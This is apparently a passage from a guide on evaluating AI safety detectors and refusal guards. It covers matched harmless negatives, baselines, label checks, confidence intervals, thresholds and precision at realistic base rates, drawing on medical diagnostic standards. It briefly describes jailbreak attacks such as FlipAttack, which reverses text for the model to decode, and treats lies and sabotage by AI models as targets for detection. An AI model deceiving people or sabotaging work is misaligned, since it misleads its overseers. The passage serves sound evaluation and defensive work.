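A reply's label can sometimes be predicted from its length, its source, the prompt, its position in the conversation or the model that wrote it. To check, the developer can train a simple classifier on these cues alone. If it separates lies from honest replies much better than chance, a detector that scores well may be relying on the same cues. The developer can then rebalance the data until each cue has the same distribution in both classes, though this may mean discarding many examples. A classifier that does no better than chance rules out only the cues it was given, so the developer should include many of them.

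Published figures sometimes reveal a surface difference between harmful and harmless test requests that a detector could exploit. Choi and colleagues put their harmful requests through six jailbreak attacks, including FlipAttack, which reverses characters or words and tells the model to decode them. The harmless counterparts seem to have stayed in plain text, because Llama Guard 3 wrongly refused exactly 3.4% of them in all six tests. If so, a rule that flags reversed text could catch every FlipAttack request without assessing whether it is harmful. MEMBRANE caught all the FlipAttack requests and refused 3.8% of the harmless counterparts. It may have recognized the harm, but testing that requires harmless requests disguised the same way, which Zhang and colleagues used.

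Two other baselines, flagging everything and flagging nothing, need no training. Every table of results should include both, because they show how a detector with no skill would score on each metric. Real systems can behave much like either one. The table shows three results from MEMBRANE's tests on AgentHarm, a set of harmful and harmless tasks for AI agents, under an attack called PAIR.

| System | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Combined score |
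|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 1.1% | 0% | 2.2 |
| TrustAgent | 96.0% | 85.2% | 25.6 |
| MEMBRANE | 55.7% | 7.4% | 69.5 |

TrustAgent has by far the best score on the harmful tasks alone. The combined score that Choi and colleagues call F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful tasks refused and the share of harmless tasks accepted. It is zero when either share is zero, as happens with both untrained baselines. The usual F1 is calculated differently and, on a balanced set, would give 67 to a system that refuses everything. A report should therefore give the formula as well as the name.

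### 6. Check the labels

Choi and colleagues also provide a good model for checking labels. Three of them rated 100 of the 320 harmless counterparts, spread across the categories of harm, without seeing each other's ratings or any model's verdict. For each request, they judged:

- whether answering it would cause real harm;
- whether it looked harmful on the surface;
- whether a user might plausibly send it.

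The first two questions separate wrong labels from difficult cases. No rater called 97 of the 100 sampled requests harmful, and no majority did so for the other three. Agreement between the raters was moderate (a kappa of 0.56), but kappa is hard to interpret when nearly all cases belong to one class. Two language models from unrelated families then rated all 320 requests, and the one that matched the human verdict more often did so on 99% of the sample.

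The check also took little time, since 300 ratings at two minutes each add up to ten hours. However, the sample contained only counterparts, so the raters presumably expected harmless requests. Mixing in some harmful ones would have tested their attention. The sample was also small. Finding no harmful requests among 100 is still compatible with about seven among the full 320. Llama Guard 3 refused only 11 of the 320 (3.4%), so more than half of its apparent false alarms could in principle be correct.

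Every negative that the detector flags is therefore worth reading, mixed with some unflagged ones so that the reviewer can't tell which were flagged. Reading only the flagged ones would favour the detector, as in the review of GLiGuard's errors.

When a judge model grades the replies, its verdicts need checking too. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million replies and found that their results differed by up to 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. They recommend checking about 100 verdicts by hand for each new attack or defence. Hand labels of both kinds of reply also let the developer correct the judge's average error.

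### 7. Choose the sizes

A few hundred lies and a few hundred matched negatives are usually enough to measure each rate to within several points. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, 75 successes in 150 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 58%. With 500 cases and a rate near 90%, the interval is about three points either way.

Ordinary negatives need a larger sample because their false positive rate should be far lower. The rule of three gives the minimum number for a detector that raises no false alarms. Planning for about ten false alarms is safer, because that many determine the rate to within roughly a factor of two. At an expected rate of 0.1%, this requires 10,000 replies.

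Labelling all 10,000 replies would be expensive, but someone only has to read the flagged ones. Lies are presumably rare in ordinary traffic, so treating every unflagged reply as honest barely changes the estimated false positive rate. This shortcut can't measure how many lies the detector misses, so the separate set of lies is used for that.

Replies from the same conversation resemble each other, so 10,000 replies from 200 conversations provide less information than 10,000 replies that each come from a different conversation. If the developer calculates a confidence interval as though the replies were independent, it will be too narrow. If the final interval includes both values that meet the original claim and values that don't, the developer has to collect more data or claim less.

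### 8. Fix the threshold on separate data

A threshold that the developer picks after seeing the test results will look better than it is. The developer should pick it on a calibration set and then keep it fixed. This uses up data, and the calibration set has to resemble the test set, unlike the one Cooney and colleagues used.

Near-copies of one example should also stay on the same side of the split. Choi and colleagues built MEMBRANE's memory from 80 harmful behaviours and tested it on 320 others, with the memory frozen during the main tests. Two different public datasets may still overlap, because 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 in *SafetyPrompts* took some or all of their examples from older ones.

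If the false positive rate on the test set is several times the rate on the calibration set, and chance can't explain the difference, the two sets probably contain different kinds of negatives. The developer should report that result without moving the threshold, because adjusting it would turn the test set into a second calibration set.

### 9. Report each group separately

Suppose the finished test has 500 lies, 500 matched honest answers and 3,000 ordinary replies. The detector gives these results:

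| Group | Flagged | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 450 of 500 | 90% | 87% to 92% |
| Matched honest answers | 50 of 500 | 10% | 8% to 13% |
| Ordinary replies | 3 of 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.02% to 0.3% |

Combining the groups would hide most of this. Overall accuracy is 97.4%, but a detector that flags nothing would get 87.5%. The pooled false positive rate is 1.5%, which is far below the rate for the matched answers and far above the rate for the ordinary ones.

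The developer's other question was how often an alarm will be right. By Bayes' rule, with the rates for lies and ordinary replies, the answers are:

| Base rate of lies | Correct flags per million replies | False alarms per million replies | Precision | Range from the uncertain false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% | 24% to 81% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 3% to 30% |

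The ranges are wide because only three false alarms determine the false positive rate. With 30 false alarms in 30,000 ordinary replies, the first range would shrink to between 39% and 57%. Adding more lies or more matched answers would hardly narrow the ranges.

Precision calculated from the wrong group can be far too high or far too low. It is 90% on the lies and matched answers alone. Applying the 10% false positive rate to real traffic with one lie in 1,000 would give less than 1%.

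The three "false alarms" among the ordinary replies could all be correct flags, unless someone has confirmed that those replies are honest. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, a random sample of 3,000 contains about three lies, and this detector would catch most of them.

A full report would include:

- the claim, and the rule for positive, negative and doubtful cases;
- the source of each group, the sampling method and anything the developer left out;
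- the number of cases and flags in each group, with confidence intervals, so that readers can calculate other metrics;
- the threshold and the data that determined it;
- the scores of the three baselines (flag everything, flag nothing and irrelevant cues only);
- the size and results of the label check, and what the raters knew;
- precision at two or more base rates, with the reason for choosing them;
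- known kinds of negative that the set lacks.

### What existing standards ask for

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and wrote a 37-item checklist. It covers several of the steps above, including confidence intervals, agreement between raters, the source of the prompts, and a comparison with how common each harm is in real use. Another item is for authors to acknowledge that passing doesn't guarantee safety against untested risks.

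None of the 37 items requires cases that a model should not refuse or flag, so a benchmark made entirely of harmful requests could satisfy the whole list. The formula that Yu and colleagues use to estimate exposure to harm has the same gap. It multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are, but has no matching term for harmless requests that the model refuses. For Claude 3 Haiku and self-harm, the formula gives about one query in 100,000. If a model refused 1% of harmless requests, that would be about one query in 100, or 1,000 times as many, though each such refusal usually does much less damage.

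In its guidance for developers, Anthropic recommends testing both cases where a behavior should occur and cases where it shouldn't. It warns that a team that only tests whether an agent searches the web when it should may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. Anthropic's team therefore tested questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes. Anthropic also recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks, since early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. That is reasonable for finding obvious faults, but a team that sees no false alarms on 25 negative cases can only conclude that the false positive rate is probably below about 11%.

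Medicine has more detailed standards. Researchers who follow STARD, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, report how they recruited participants, whether they chose the threshold in advance, and which other conditions the people without the disease had. The last item describes the kind of negatives the study used.

QUADAS-2 is a tool for judging the risk of bias in such studies. As *Dried blood spots PCR assays to screen congenital cytomegalovirus infection* explains, it covers patient selection, the test itself, the reference standard that supplies the true diagnosis, and the flow of patients through the study. *Kidney injury molecule 1 in the early detection of acute kidney injury* used it and found a high risk of bias from patient selection in 14 of 41 studies. It lists separately recruited controls and thresholds chosen after the fact among the common causes. *Diagnosis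 of human brucellosis* raises concerns about studies that used healthy people as controls or had no group without the disease, the medical equivalents of easy and missing negatives.

### Evidence and judgment behind the standards

Medical researchers have measured how much some of these flaws matter. Their usual measure is the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it:

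TPR / (1 − TPR) ÷ FPR / (1 − FPR).

*Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) examined 184 studies of 218 tests. The threefold overstatement that Pavlou and colleagues cite from it refers to the odds ratio, not to accuracy, so the inflation is considerable but smaller than "threefold" suggests. For example, a test that appears to have a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% has an odds ratio of 81. Dividing that by three gives 27, which corresponds to rates of about 84% and 16%.

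Later evidence is less certain. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, which covers 487 studies, found the highest accuracy in studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls. Their odds ratio was 4.9 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3, so this result alone doesn't show that this design inflates accuracy.

The effect of study design also varies between individual tests. In *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection*, one type of antibody test had a specificity of 99.3% in case-control studies and 96.1% in the others, which means false positive rates of 0.7% and 3.9%. By contrast, *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* reports that leaving out four studies with separate control groups made no material difference. Only five studies remained, though,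 so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

These comparisons are between studies that may differ in other ways. Experiments in AI safety give more direct evidence on the effect of negatives, because researchers can change the negatives while keeping the detector and the positives the same. The table lists the main evidence for each practice.

| Practice | Main support |
|---|---|
| Use negatives that resemble real or difficult cases | medical comparisons, and AI experiments such as von Klinski and colleagues' |
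| Remove irrelevant cues | AI experiments such as Kale and Vishwanath's |
| Hide the test's result from the people assigning labels | medical comparison: odds ratio 1.3 times as high without this (interval 1.0 to 1.9) |
| Describe the population | medical comparison: odds ratio 1.4 times as high without this (1.1 to 1.7) |
| Report intervals and adjust precision for the base rate | mathematics |
| Choose the threshold on separate data | statistical reasoning |
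| Start with 20 to 50 tasks, or check 100 labels | practical judgment |
| Follow the 37-item checklist as a whole | engineering principles and judgment |

The two odds ratios for labels and populations come from Lijmer and colleagues. A missing description can't itself inflate a test's accuracy, so it is probably a sign of other weaknesses. Yu and colleagues' survey documents what benchmarks leave out, but it doesn't show that following the checklist makes benchmarks better at predicting real harm. Developers' advice mostly comes from experience with their own products. OpenAI acknowledges this for evaluations designed for a particular organisation's needs, and thinks definitive processes for them have yet to emerge.

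### The cost of negatives

For refusal tests, running negative examples takes little compute. Beyer and colleagues point out that a harmless request needs a single reply, while a common automated attack makes 256,000 passes through the model for each harmful request. Most of the effort goes into writing and labelling the negatives, and one objection is that this effort could go into finding more dangerous failures instead.

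Beyer and colleagues also present the case for small test sets, which let researchers with little computing power try out ideas quickly and can still reveal large effects. These are good reasons to use fewer cases, but not to leave out negatives. Even 25 harmful and 25 harmless requests would reveal a guard that refuses everything.

Medicine has a cheaper design that avoids some of the bias of separate controls. Researchers start with one group of people who might have the disease, then run the new test on those who turn out to have it and on a sample of those who don't. In simulations on patients with suspected blood clots, *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* found average results similar to those from testing everyone. The design saves the most money when the disease is rare or the test is expensive. An evaluator could use it for long agent tasks that a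 monitor processes slowly. It helps less with a fast probe, because every case still needs a label, and labeling then takes more effort than running the probe.

Sometimes a representative sample isn't practical. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues, in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, note that researchers advise against separate controls except in the earliest evaluations of a test. They still used separate controls in a study of hearing screening for children starting school, because hearing loss was so rare. Lies and sabotage by AI models are also rare, so evaluators often have to produce the positives artificially. Ordinary negatives are still easy to find, so the rarity of positives is no reason to leave negatives out.

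### When positive cases are enough

A stronger objection is that some failures justify a fix on their own. If a model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent, its developer can decide to fix it without knowing how it handles harmless requests. Tests with only positive cases are good at finding such failures and quick to repeat after every change to a model.

If a model fails some requests in a test set that contains only harmful ones, the evaluator can say that it gave harmful help with those particular requests. If it passes all of 100, the evaluator can say that its failure rate on requests of that kind is probably below 3%. Neither result shows that the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and a higher score after an update doesn't show that it has become better at this.

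A test set of only positive cases can support a broader claim if the negatives come from another source. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set their thresholds to flag a fixed share of real conversations. With a threshold set this way, a test on harmful requests alone measures what share of them the classifier catches at a known flag rate on ordinary traffic. The evaluator should report both rates together, and should still test the classifier on matched negatives before claiming that it can distinguish a chemistry student's request from a poisoner's.
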